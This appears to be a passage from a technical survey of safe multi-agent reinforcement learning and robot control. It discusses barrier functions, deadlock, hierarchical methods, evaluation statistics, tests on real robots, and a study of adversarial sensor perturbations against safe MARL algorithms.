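*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) presents Def-MARL, which balances task performance and safety through a single number, $z$, an upper bound on the task cost, such as travel time. The inner problem is to train a policy for each value of $z$ that minimizes the larger of the worst safety violation and the amount by which the task cost exceeds $z$. The outer problem is to find the smallest $z$ whose policy is safe.

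Suppose a fast route takes 10 seconds but comes 0.2 metres too close to an obstacle, and a slow one takes 16 seconds and keeps clear. With a time bound of $z = 12$ seconds, the slow route is 4 seconds over, so the policy selects the fast one. With $z = 16$, the slow route is within the bound and the policy selects it. In operation, each robot searches for its own smallest safe $z$ using a learned safety estimate that depends only on its local observations. If that estimate is too optimistic, the robot chooses a value that is too low.

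Wang and colleagues base their method, HJB-GNN, on the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which describes the lowest total cost still to come in a continuous-time problem. HJB-GNN learns this value along with a barrier function and a policy. The ideal action combines a pull towards the goal with a push away from danger, and a multiplier sets the strength of the push. A formula gives the multiplier for the current situation, unlike in primal-dual training. The multiplier is zero if heading for the goal is already safe and otherwise just large enough to meet the barrier condition.

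In the line example, robot 1 plans to drive at 1.2 metres per second and robot 2 at 0.4. The formula takes robot 2's speed as given and removes the whole excess from robot 1's, slowing it to 0.6. But if robot 2 calculates at the same moment, it also removes the whole excess and backs away at 0.2. At the next calculation, each robot detects that the other is slow enough and returns to its planned speed, which is unsafe when both do it. Wang and colleagues recognise that this dependence on neighbours' actions makes the formula harder to use in a distributed system, and they train a network to imitate it so that each robot can act on local observations.

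Their theorem guarantees both safety and arrival at every goal if a valid barrier function and a suitable value function exist. Much of this guarantee depends on the second assumption, which does not always hold. For example, no suitable value function exists for two robots that must swap places on a single track, because they cannot both arrive safely. The formula also does not account for motor limits. If robot 2 approached at 5 metres per second from 2 metres away, robot 1 would have to reverse at 4 metres per second. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the training losses encourage the networks to have the required properties but do not guarantee them.

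They trained all four methods with 8 agents and tested them in a square 4.5 metres wide. The table shows the share of agents that reached their goals without a collision.

| Method | 32 agents | 128 agents | 320 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HJB-GNN | 99.7% | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| GCBF+ | 99.6% | 96.3% | 74.5% |
| DGPPO | 72.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Def-MARL | 32.8% | 0.5% | 0.03% |

An agent that stops safely short of its goal counts as a failure, so the low figures for DGPPO and Def-MARL do not mean that nearly all their agents collided. The comparison also comes from the paper that introduced HJB-GNN and was run at densities far above those in training, although it used the official programs and gave the two weaker methods 15 times as many training steps.

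With 320 agents in the same square, almost all HJB-GNN agents avoided collisions, compared with fewer than 85 per cent of GCBF+ agents. In a simulation of 320 drones in a cube 2 metres wide, more than 78 per cent avoided collisions with HJB-GNN and fewer than 60 per cent did with GCBF+. Up to about 70 drones could therefore have collided even with HJB-GNN.

### Real drones, delay and sensing range

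Both GCBF+ and HJB-GNN have controlled up to eight small Crazyflie drones in flight. In the main GCBF+ test, six drones swapped places across a circle in 32 trials without a collision. The 95 per cent upper bound on the collision risk is still almost 9 per cent per trial. GCBF+ drones also succeeded in all eight trials with large obstacles, avoided an obstacle that a person moved around, and landed on moving ground robots. HJB-GNN drones swapped places without collisions in four settings, one with a large moving obstacle, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often they repeated each test.

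These tests left out some difficulties of real operation. A separate computer ran the policies and sent commands by radio. The GCBF+ drones had no laser scanners, so the program used their known positions to calculate what a scanner would have detected. Wang and colleagues used an external tracking system because the drones' own position estimates arrived with a significant delay.

Delay can break the guarantee even if the barrier function is correct. Suppose the two robots on the line start from rest 2 metres apart and always close at the full speed that $\alpha = 1$ allows, but their measurements are half a second old and so show a wider gap than the real one. The robots break the 1-metre limit after about 1.4 seconds, whereas without the delay they would never reach it.

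Sensing range limits how fast robots can safely approach each other. The simulated GCBF+ robots had a sensing radius of 0.5 metres and had to keep their centres at least 0.1 metres apart. If each could brake at 1 metre per second squared, the formula for braking robots gives a maximum closing speed of $\sqrt{4 \times 0.4}$, or about 1.3 metres per second. Above that speed, they would detect each other too late to keep that distance. The GCBF+ paper assumes that the range is always long enough.

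The policy also relies on the other robots following it. A forklift with a human driver does not, so a robot that meets one must satisfy the condition alone. If the forklift approaches at 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, the robot on the line must back away at 0.5 metres per second, which requires free space behind it.

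## Joining the allocator to a safety layer

A team with a good allocator and a sound safety layer can still fail to finish any task. In the earlier example of two robots and two tasks, the best assignment takes 4 minutes in total and the greedy one takes 10. Suppose robot 1 and task A are at the west end of a single-lane aisle, and robot 2 and task B are at the east end. The best assignment sends robot 1 east and robot 2 west, so they meet head-on in the aisle. The safety layer stops them a metre apart, and neither reaches its task. The greedy assignment keeps each robot at its own end. Robot 2 is slow at task B, but the team finishes both tasks after 9 minutes.

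Each cost in the allocator's table is correct for a robot alone in the aisle, but none depends on what the other robot does. The best plan would keep the low-cost assignment and make robot 2 wait until robot 1 has left the aisle, finishing both tasks within 4 minutes. But the allocator only assigns tasks and the safety layer only limits speeds, so neither controls which robot goes first.

### Safe but stuck

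The robots in the aisle are in deadlock. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, define this for robots with barrier-function filters. Robot $i$ is in deadlock if

$$v_i = 0, \qquad u_i^* = 0, \qquad \hat u_i \ne 0, \qquad p_i \ne p_i^{\text{goal}},$$

where $v_i$ is its velocity, $p_i$ its position, $\hat u_i$ the acceleration that its controller proposes and $u_i^*$ the acceleration that the filter allows. The robot stands still away from its goal, and the filter cancels every attempt to move.

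The robots on a line from the previous section show how this happens. When they are exactly 1 metre apart, the filter allows no closing speed. If each robot has its own filter, both stop, whatever they propose. A joint filter can keep them moving if their proposals are unequal. If they propose 1.2 and 0.4 metres per second, it subtracts 0.8 from each, so robot 1 advances at 0.4 and robot 2 backs away at the same speed. But many controllers propose lower speeds as a robot nears its goal. Robot 1's proposal then shrinks as it advances, while robot 2's grows as it backs away. If the proposals become equal before robot 2 has left the aisle, both robots stop.

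Grover and colleagues describe deadlock as a balance between the pull towards the goal and the push from the safety constraint. They prove that deadlock states lie on the edge of the safe set. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) adds that robots deadlock to stay safe when a violation is imminent, which means the filter is working correctly when it traps them.

A safety property, such as "never collide", requires that something bad never happens. A liveness property, such as "deliver every order eventually", requires that something good eventually happens. Robots that stand in the aisle forever satisfy the first property but violate the second, and a barrier-function theorem covers only the first. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) acknowledged that deadlocked robots are safe but cannot complete their tasks.

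Liveness is also harder to monitor. A collision happens at a definite moment, but an order that has not arrived after an hour may still arrive later. Operators can replace "eventually" with a deadline, such as 20 minutes, which a program can check.

A small random push may free deadlocked robots, but Grover and colleagues warn that the robots may get stuck again. Their method uses the geometry of the deadlock to steer the robots out, and they tested it in simulations with two and three robots, and on real robots. The complexity of the analysis grows roughly exponentially with the number of robots.

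In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) try to prevent deadlock instead. A matrix in their filter sets how readily each robot yields to each other robot, and they derive conditions on the matrix and the robots' ordinary controllers that rule out deadlock. The filter may violate the barrier condition by a bounded amount, so they widen the safety margin to compensate. They tested it only in simulation.

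### Allocators that ignore the safety layer

The simplest design runs the allocator first and the safety layer afterwards. In *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026), each robot chooses a task, computes a velocity towards it and corrects that velocity with a barrier-function filter. The robots keep updating their estimates of each other's positions and can change tasks in response. But two robots stuck in an aisle do not move, so new estimates may lead to the same assignment.

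In the simulator from *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), a robot announces the next cell it will enter before moving, and it stays put if another robot occupies or claims that cell. It then replans, waits or temporarily sets aside a target that it has repeatedly failed to reach. When a robot has no valid target, its allocator chooses a new one, so the robots in the aisle could eventually end up with the 10-minute assignment. However, the announcements do not coordinate the allocators, so the conflict affects the assignment only after the robots have blocked each other.

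An allocator can also keep robots from meeting head-on in corridors. Lee, Sim and Nam (2025), in *Very Large-scale Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Challenging Environments via Robot Redistribution*, divide a map into junctions and stretches of corridor, count the robots and tasks in each, and move only surplus robots. Suppose three robots must leave one area, two for the next area and one for an area beyond it. If the next area already has a robot, that robot goes to the farther area instead, and the three arriving robots stop in the next area. This is meant to prevent any two robots from using the same stretch in opposite directions.

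In the aisle example, each end has one robot and one task, so no robot crosses and the method chooses the 10-minute assignment. But it treats the robots as interchangeable, so it would make the same choice even if robot 2 needed 9 hours for task B. It also needs a central program with a map and the positions of all robots and tasks.

### Choosing skills above a barrier function

If the upper level trains while the safety layer is active, it can learn from the delays the layer causes. The head-on assignment would bring no reward, so the upper level would learn to choose other assignments or make one robot wait. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) applies this idea to crowded places where a robot may be unable to avoid all its neighbours at once. The robots learn to stay out of such places, while a safety filter corrects their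 actions.

Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, train two levels together. In their traffic simulations, each vehicle has five skills: cruising, speeding up, yielding, and changing lane to the left or right. The method works as follows:

1. The upper policy chooses a skill based on what the vehicle observes. It trains with central information and a reward for the whole team.
2. The skill sets a target. For example, yielding might lower the target speed from 10 to 8 metres per second.
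3. At each step, a quadratic program computes the steering and acceleration. It must meet the barrier condition for every nearby vehicle and the edge of the road, but it may miss the skill's target. A trained network sets the program's parameters, such as the size of the safety zones.
4. The skill ends when the vehicle reaches the target or runs out of time. That vehicle then chooses a new skill while the others continue with theirs.

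The time limit stops a vehicle from attempting an impossible lane change forever, but it does not guarantee that the next skill will work better.

The table shows the share of vehicles that reached their destinations without crashing or leaving the road. In the "random skills" version, the barrier functions stayed on but the upper level chose skills at random.

| Environment | Vehicles | Best earlier method | Random skills | HMARL-CBF |
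|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 15 | 48% | 94% | 99% |
| Intersection | 30 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| Roundabout | 30 | 85% | 68% | 99% |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 75% | 65% | 99% |
| Tollgate | 40 | 11% | 91% | 99% |

The earlier methods had no barrier functions, so the comparison with random skills shows more clearly what the upper level learned. At the bottleneck, the trained upper level raised success from 65 per cent with random skills to 99 per cent and cut the average journey time by more than half. According to the paper's safety theorem, vehicles stay safe whichever skills they choose, so the failures with random skills should all be vehicles that got stuck. Ahmad and colleagues do not report stuck vehicles and crashes separately, so the results cannot confirm this.

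The theorem also assumes that the quadratic program always has a solution, but there may be none for a vehicle caught between others, as happened with the robot in the previous section. The program used a simplified model of the vehicles, while a more detailed physics engine simulated their motion.

The policies still performed well when team size changed moderately. At the merge, policies trained with 15 vehicles had success rates above 99 per cent with 10 vehicles and 98 per cent with 20. At the intersection, success fell from 97 per cent with the 30 vehicles used in training to 94 per cent with 40. The tests used at most a third more vehicles than training did, so they provide little evidence about much larger teams.

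At the intersection, narrowing the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 metres lowered the success rate from 97 to 90 per cent. Some vehicles that tried to change lanes hit the edge of the road, and others got stuck until the simulator removed them.

### Choosing subgoals above a constraint manifold

In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train only the upper level of the hierarchy. Every eight steps, this level gives each agent a subgoal, a nearby point to head for. A fixed controller below turns the subgoal into a safe action.

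For the two robots on a line, the safety rule is $h = 1 - D \le 0$, where $D$ is the distance between them. (The sign is the opposite of a barrier function's.) The method adds a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$ and requires

$$h + \mu = 0.$$

At 2 metres, $h = -1$ and $\mu = 1$. The combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. Every point on it is safe because $\mu$ cannot be negative. The controller allows only movements along this surface, so the robots use up slack as they approach each other.

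The slack changes at the rate $\kappa(\mu)\,u_\mu$, where $u_\mu$ is an artificial control and $\kappa(0) = 0$, so it shrinks more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If $\kappa(\mu) = \mu$ and $u_\mu$ is never below $-1$, the limits on closing speed are the same as under the barrier condition with $\alpha = 1$. This method is faster in practice because a matrix formula replaces the quadratic program. Guo and colleagues estimate that a full training run takes about 9 hours with the formula and 137 with the quadratic program.

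In the full method, the required distance includes room to brake. By the theorem, the whole team stays safe if every agent starts on its own manifold and follows the controller, assuming continuous time, accurate measurements of neighbours and enough freedom of movement. A robot on a flat floor can respond exactly to at most two active constraints, so the theorem does not cover one hemmed in by three others. In the experiments, fewer than 2 per cent of agents became unsafe, and Guo and colleagues attribute these cases to such departures from the assumptions.

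The proof also seems to require each robot to know the other's acceleration. Braking distance depends on both robots' speeds, so its rate of change depends on both accelerations. Under the stated assumptions, however, each robot knows only its neighbours' positions and velocities, and both robots choose their accelerations at the same moment.

The experiments also compared the full method with a simple controller that heads for the goal, with the same safety layer but no learned subgoals. "Safe" is the share of agents that stayed safe throughout, and "arrived" is the share that also reached their goals.

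| Task | Safe, layer alone | Arrived, layer alone | Safe, with subgoals | Arrived, with subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals in any order | 97.6% | 49.2% | 99.8% | 87.3% |
| Reach fixed goals | 98.8% | 71.0% | 99.7% | 71.9% |
| Form a line | 96.9% | 48.2% | 99.7% | 85.8% |
| Reach fixed goals, with steering | 97.2% | 54.7% | 98.6% | 64.7% |
| Drones, simple dynamics | 99.6% | 42.9% | 99.8% | 93.7% |
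| Drones, realistic dynamics | 98.6% | 94.9% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

With the layer alone, almost half the agents in the first task stayed safe but did not reach a goal, and learned subgoals cut this share to about an eighth. The subgoals barely helped the agents with fixed goals in the second row, more than a quarter of which still stayed safe without arriving. A likely reason for the difference is that agents free to cover any goal can swap goals when they block each other. The episodes were short, so some agents may have been slow rather than deadlocked. The large gain for the simpler drones may also have another cause, since only 40 per cent of them arrived even without the safety layer.

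Guo and colleagues trained the agents in groups of three and tested the policies with up to 21 agents or obstacles on a map of the same size. Safety stayed close to 100 per cent, and success was higher than for the other methods in most tests. The comparison included DGPPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian but not HMARL-CBF, so it is unclear which of the two hierarchical methods works better.

### Risk as a cost of assignment

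An allocator can also take predicted risk into account before it assigns a task. Vassiliades (2026), in *From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing*, proposes this for groups of people, robots and software agents. Each participant offers options, such as surveying a stairwell, and predicts how each might turn out. A central clearinghouse then chooses the assignment that maximises

$$\sum_{\tau} \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[U(G_\tau)\big] - \lambda\,\rho(G_\tau)\Big),$$

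where $G_\tau$ is the uncertain outcome of task $\tau$, $U$ its usefulness, $\rho$ its risk and $\lambda$ the weight given to risk. The assignment must also respect deadlines, safety limits and shared resources.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a drone reports a 90 per cent chance of surveying a stairwell and an 82 per cent chance of finishing within the six-minute deadline. The clearinghouse could send the drone and keep a slower but safer ground robot as a backup. Afterwards, it compares the prediction with the result so it can require larger safety margins from participants whose predictions are often overconfident.

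Participants can report a few figures, as the drone does, instead of full probability distributions. In the simplest version, they only list what they can do, and the clearinghouse learns the risks from past records. A person could take part through a tablet that turns actions such as treating the injured into options.

In the aisle example, let usefulness be minus the expected minutes, and let risk be the chance of missing a deadline. Suppose each task has a 90 per cent risk under the head-on assignment and a 5 per cent risk under the slower one. With $\lambda = 5$, the head-on assignment scores $-4 - 5 \times 1.8 = -13$ and the slower one scores $-10 - 5 \times 0.1 = -10.5$, so the clearinghouse correctly chooses the slower one.

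But each robot predicts only its own trip. If each reports a 1 per cent risk because the aisle is currently empty, the head-on assignment scores $-4 - 5 \times 0.02 = -4.1$, so the allocator chooses it. Listing the aisle as a shared resource that only one robot can use at a time would prevent this, but someone has to know about the problem in advance. Past records would help only if they include what the other robot was doing.

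Nobody has yet tested the proposal in an experiment. Vassiliades describes scenarios in disaster response, local power grids and city maintenance, and suggests first comparing the proposal with auctions and central schedulers in a simulated disaster. For safety-critical uses, the paper recommends adding shields. Participants would then have to include the time they might spend blocked in their predictions.

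## Tests on benchmarks, on real robots and under attack

Most of the guarantees described so far depend on assumptions that trained networks and real machines only partly meet, so researchers have to test how safe a trained team actually is. The results depend on what they count and how many times they count it.

### What the scores measure

Studies of safe teams usually report the reward, the average cost per episode or the share of episodes without a violation. The same policies can rank differently on these measures. The table shows results from Zheng and colleagues' package-pushing task, this time with two obstacles.

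| Method | Reward | Reached the goal | Kept clear | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, without limits | 112.0 | 38.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 102.6 | 26.6% | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| SafeDiSTL | 104.5 | 23.8% | 55.4% | 16.2% |

MAPPO has the highest reward and the most arrivals, but it almost always hits an obstacle. The last column shows that MAPPO-Lagrangian both arrives and keeps clear in 4.5 per cent of episodes, compared with the about 6.1 per cent expected if the two outcomes were unrelated. The team probably made little progress in some of the safe episodes, because a package that never gets near an obstacle can't hit it.

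Some scores combine performance and safety. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) adds the task cost to the penalty for violations, so a total of 10 may come from a slow, safe team (10 + 0) or a fast, dangerous one (4 + 6). The paper therefore also reports the share of episodes with any violation. Like a chance constraint, this measure does not reflect how many violations occur in each episode.

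Guo and colleagues count safe agents instead of safe episodes, so their results do not establish how often an episode includes an unsafe agent. If 99.7 per cent of agents stay safe in episodes with 21 agents, the share of episodes with an unsafe agent can be anywhere from 0.3 per cent, if whole teams fail together, to 6.3 per cent, if no episode has more than one unsafe agent.

The cost function may cover only part of the danger. In the HalfCheetah benchmark, a miss by 8 metres has the same cost as a crash, because both fall within the 9-metre limit. In another benchmark, two robotic hands turn objects around each other, and the cost is 1 whenever one particular finger bends too far, but there is no cost for dropping an object.

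Comparisons also depend on how well researchers tune the older methods. A method can look unsafe because its penalty is too small, or overly cautious because its penalty is too large. Guo and colleagues ran one competing method with three fixed penalties and with a penalty that grew during training, and they tried several multiplier step sizes for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Their comparison is more convincing than one that uses a single setting for each method.

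### What a clean record proves

Suppose each mission has the same probability $p$ of a violation, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ missions without any violation is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 clean missions, the true rate could therefore still be 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet with 10,000 missions a year would have violations in about 30 of them. After 100 clean episodes, the default number in the *Epigraph Form* paper, the rate could be 3 per cent. For small $n$ the exact formula is better, and it gives a bound of 26 per cent after ten clean runs. If one of 1,000 missions has a violation, the bound rises from 3 to about 4.7 in 1,000.

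The bound applies only to the tested policy under the test conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested six policies per method, each from the same 500 starting positions per obstacle setting. If all 3,000 episodes had been free of violations, the average violation rate of those six policies would probably be below 0.1 per cent. But an engineer who trains a seventh policy needs to know how often training produces a bad policy, and there are only six trials of that. Even if all six policies were good, the chance that the next one is bad could still be 39 per cent.

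This matters in practice because training runs differ. In the table above, SafeDiSTL's share of episodes without contact has a standard deviation of 13.6 percentage points across training runs.

### Rare failures, changed conditions and breakdowns

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a test of 100. More episodes help only if they include the circumstances that cause the failure. For example, a million simulated missions on a dry floor would not reveal failures that happen only on a wet one.

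A robot that breaks down in the middle of an aisle becomes an obstacle of a kind the others may never have met in training. Suppose this happens in one mission out of 200, and half of these breakdowns lead to a collision. A test of 100 ordinary missions has a 61 per cent chance of containing no breakdown, so it is more efficient to stop one robot on purpose in every test mission. After 300 such missions without a collision, the risk of a collision following a breakdown is probably below 1 per cent. Testers can then multiply this risk by the breakdown rate to estimate the risk in ordinary missions.

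### A money budget for a team of language models

The cost of running a team of language models is much easier to measure than danger, because every message costs money and the provider's bill gives the exact amount. *MeterRouter* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to keep such a team within a budget for each question.

They train a small network called a router, not the language models. The router builds the team one agent at a time. At each step it either stops or chooses the next agent's role, the model that will fill that role, and which earlier agents' messages the new agent will read. After the agent finishes, the router subtracts the actual cost from the budget before choosing again.

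Training starts by imitating teams that answered correctly. The router then tries several teams for the same question, and training favours those that score better than the group's average. The score for a question is

$$U = S - \gamma\,\frac{C}{B},$$

where $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the money spent, $B$ is the budget and $\gamma$ here is the weight given to spending, not a discount factor. The formal limit is soft, because it caps the expected cost for each question.

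On every call, a mask also removes models the team cannot afford, and a cap limits the length of the answer. Suppose 1 cent remains, and a model charges 3 dollars per million tokens (pieces of text) it reads and 15 dollars per million it writes. Reading 2,000 tokens costs 0.6 cents, and a minimum answer of 200 tokens costs 0.3 cents. If the router must keep 0.05 cents for a later agent, the total is 0.95 cents, so the model stays available. A model at twice the price would need 1.85 cents, so the mask removes it.

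Xu and colleagues tested their system on five benchmarks with models in three price classes. They report accuracy comparable to that of the strongest multi-agent systems, at 82 per cent lower cost than the strongest rival router. They write that the team rarely exceeds its budget, but a hard limit would require that it never does. The system can track its spending because a central program runs the agents in sequence and always has the current balance. Robots that share a budget and act simultaneously lack this advantage.

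### Two robots tending machines

Few studies test learned task allocation on real robots. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*, Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026) trained robots that collect finished parts from machines and take them to a drop-off area. One policy chooses which machine a robot serves and drives it there, without a separate allocator.

Their algorithm, FMAPPO, is MAPPO with a new way of processing observations. Each robot has two laser scanners that together cover all directions. One part of the network condenses 540 distance measurements into eight numbers. Other parts encode the machines, the drop-off area and the other robot, and an attention mechanism combines the results. The policy then outputs forward and sideways speeds.

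The method handles safety through the reward, without a cost limit, shield or barrier function. A robot gains 15 for collecting a part and 30 for delivering it, and loses 25 for a new collision and 1 for every step it lasts. If a brief collision lets a robot collect and deliver one more part, the robot still gains about 20 overall, which is the weakness of collision penalties described at the start.

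Training used 256 simulated copies of a 6 by 6 metre arena with two robots, two machines and one drop-off area in random positions. The researchers repeated the training seven times for each method. The table shows averages over the last 200 training episodes. Each episode lasted 15 seconds, during which the machines could produce at most four parts.

| Measure | MAPPO | SMAPPO, another variant | FMAPPO |
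|---|---|---|---|
| Parts collected | 2.50 | 3.33 | 3.71 |
| Parts delivered | 1.62 | 2.77 | 3.34 |
| Collisions | 2.06 | 1.99 | 1.69 |
| Safety score | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

FMAPPO's figure of 1.69 collisions in 15 seconds may overstate the danger, because the program counts a collision whenever the safety circles around two objects overlap, even if the objects don't touch. Each robot's circle has a radius of half a metre, and an overlap between two robots counts twice.

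The safety score is harder to defend. It is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \text{collisions} / (\text{parts collected} + \text{parts delivered})},$$

so a team can improve it by working faster without avoiding a single collision. In a further experiment with random processing times, FMAPPO had 2.02 collisions per episode instead of 1.69, yet its score rose to 0.84 because the robots handled more parts.

Abdalwhab and colleagues also removed parts of the observation. Collisions rose by 21 per cent without the laser data and by 13 per cent without the velocities, but neither increase was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Removing both, along with the robots' orientation, raised collisions from 1.69 to 2.33, a statistically significant increase.

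#### From simulation to the floor

The researchers then loaded one trained policy onto two real robots without further training. Each robot is a wheeled base with an arm, but the arms stayed disabled. A robot "collected" a part by reaching a box that represented a machine, while a laptop simulated the machines' production. The test therefore covers task choice and driving but not gripping.

Each robot computed its own position and actions. It also received the machines' status and, over a wireless network, the other robot's position, speed and load. The policy is decentralised in that no central program directs the robots, but it still relies on communication. The reported experiments added noise to the robots' data but did not cut the connection.

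The test consisted of seven one-minute runs with two robots. In four runs, each robot had an obvious machine to serve. The other three used a harder layout, where both robots started equally far from both machines and had to share a drop-off area in a corner. The only contact was a light touch against a box.

Contact occurred in one of the seven runs, so the true share of runs with contact could be as high as 52 per cent. The researchers also analysed 63 trips from six of the runs. These give detail about how the robots moved, but they are not 63 independent safety tests, because trips within a run share the same layout and equipment. None of the rival methods ran on the real robots.

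#### The command rate

The researchers trained the policy at 20 new commands per second, then tested it at other rates, first in simulation with realistic noise and a speed limit of half a metre per second. They ran ten tests for each rate and layout. In the easy layout, the rate made no difference to the number of parts delivered. In the harder one, raising it from 10 to 120 commands per second increased deliveries from 8.0 to 9.9 and cut average collisions from 0.4 to zero, although the drop in collisions was not statistically significant.

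The real robots did not benefit in the same way. In the easy layout, throughput rose when the rate increased from 20 to 40 commands per second, then fell at higher rates. In the harder layout, throughput declined slightly as the rate increased. The smallest distance between the robots also tended to shrink as the rate rose to 60. At 120, performance dropped so much that the researchers did not test this rate in the harder layout.

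The command rate that worked best in simulation worked worst on the real robots. Abdalwhab and colleagues point out that the scanners deliver only about 34 measurements per second, so at 120 commands per second the policy acts on the same scan three or four times. Stale scans alone may not explain the result, because a robot travelling at half a metre per second moves only 1.5 centimetres between scans. The researchers also mention delays in communication, position estimates and motor control, which their simulator left out or simplified.

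### False sensor readings

An attacker, unlike random noise, can choose the errors that do the most harm. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Taozheng Zhu, Shixiong Jiang and Fanxin Kong test how four safe algorithms perform when someone falsifies what some of the agents observe. The algorithms are MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian, HASAC-Lag and WCMASAC. MAPPO-Lagrangian and HASAC-Lag use multipliers, while WCMASAC estimates the whole distribution of costs so that it can guard against bad cases.

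The attacker in this study has full access to the state, the trained policies and the critics. It can alter only the observations of a few randomly chosen agents, each reading within a small bound, and cannot change the agents' actions or training. It aims to raise the safety cost while leaving the reward intact, so that an operator who monitors only performance notices nothing. It coordinates the false readings across agents and accounts for the other agents' attempts to compensate.

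The table shows the average cost per episode in a task where six agents control two robotic hands. In the last two columns, three of the six agents receive false readings.

| Algorithm | No attack | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 50.1 |

Every algorithm became less safe under attack, and in all four cases the reward was slightly higher under the strongest attack than without one. High-reward actions often lie close to the safety limit, so pushing agents towards them can raise both reward and safety cost. On HalfCheetah, an attack designed only to increase reward led to the highest safety cost.

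Random errors of the same size did almost as much damage to MACPO and HASAC-Lag as the deliberate attack, so an ordinary sensor fault may be nearly as dangerous to these two algorithms as an attacker. The random errors also lowered the reward by 5 to 8 per cent, which makes them easier to notice. MAPPO-Lagrangian and WCMASAC coped well with random errors but not with deliberate ones, so a test with random errors alone would have made them look more robust than they are.

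Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the extra cost from false readings that last one step:

$$2m^2\,\epsilon\, L\, c\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of agents under attack, $\epsilon$ the largest error in a reading, $L$ a measure of how sharply a policy reacts to small changes in its observations, $c$ a limit on one agent's influence on the cost, and $p$ the highest probability that any joint action leads to an unsafe state. The number of attacked agents is squared because, as it grows, more agents change their behaviour and together they can affect the cost more.

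Attacking three agents instead of one raises this bound ninefold, but the measured damage grew much more slowly. The extra cost rose from 8.3 to 21.4 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and from 40.4 to 63.7 for MACPO. Larger errors did not always make the attack stronger. The bound gives the maximum damage rather than the expected damage, but in both the bound and the experiments, the number of agents under attack matters more than the size of the errors.

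All of these tests took place in simulators, and few real attackers would have complete access to the policies and critics. Speed is another obstacle, since the attack needed about 0.6 seconds per step in the robotic-hand simulator, while the factory robots received a new command at least every 0.05 seconds.

The study tested no defences, but Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted safety cost with the observed one, and raising an alarm when cost rises while reward looks normal. This should work better for MAPPO-Lagrangian than for MACPO. MAPPO-Lagrangian has no unsafe steps without an attack, so 21 in one episode would stand out. MACPO has 66 even without an attack, and its cost under attack varies by about 40 from episode to episode. Zhu and colleagues also suggest training policies to tolerate false readings, which has helped single agents.

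Any such alarm needs at least one measurement the attacker hasn't altered. Shields and barrier functions, which the study did not include, also depend on correct readings.
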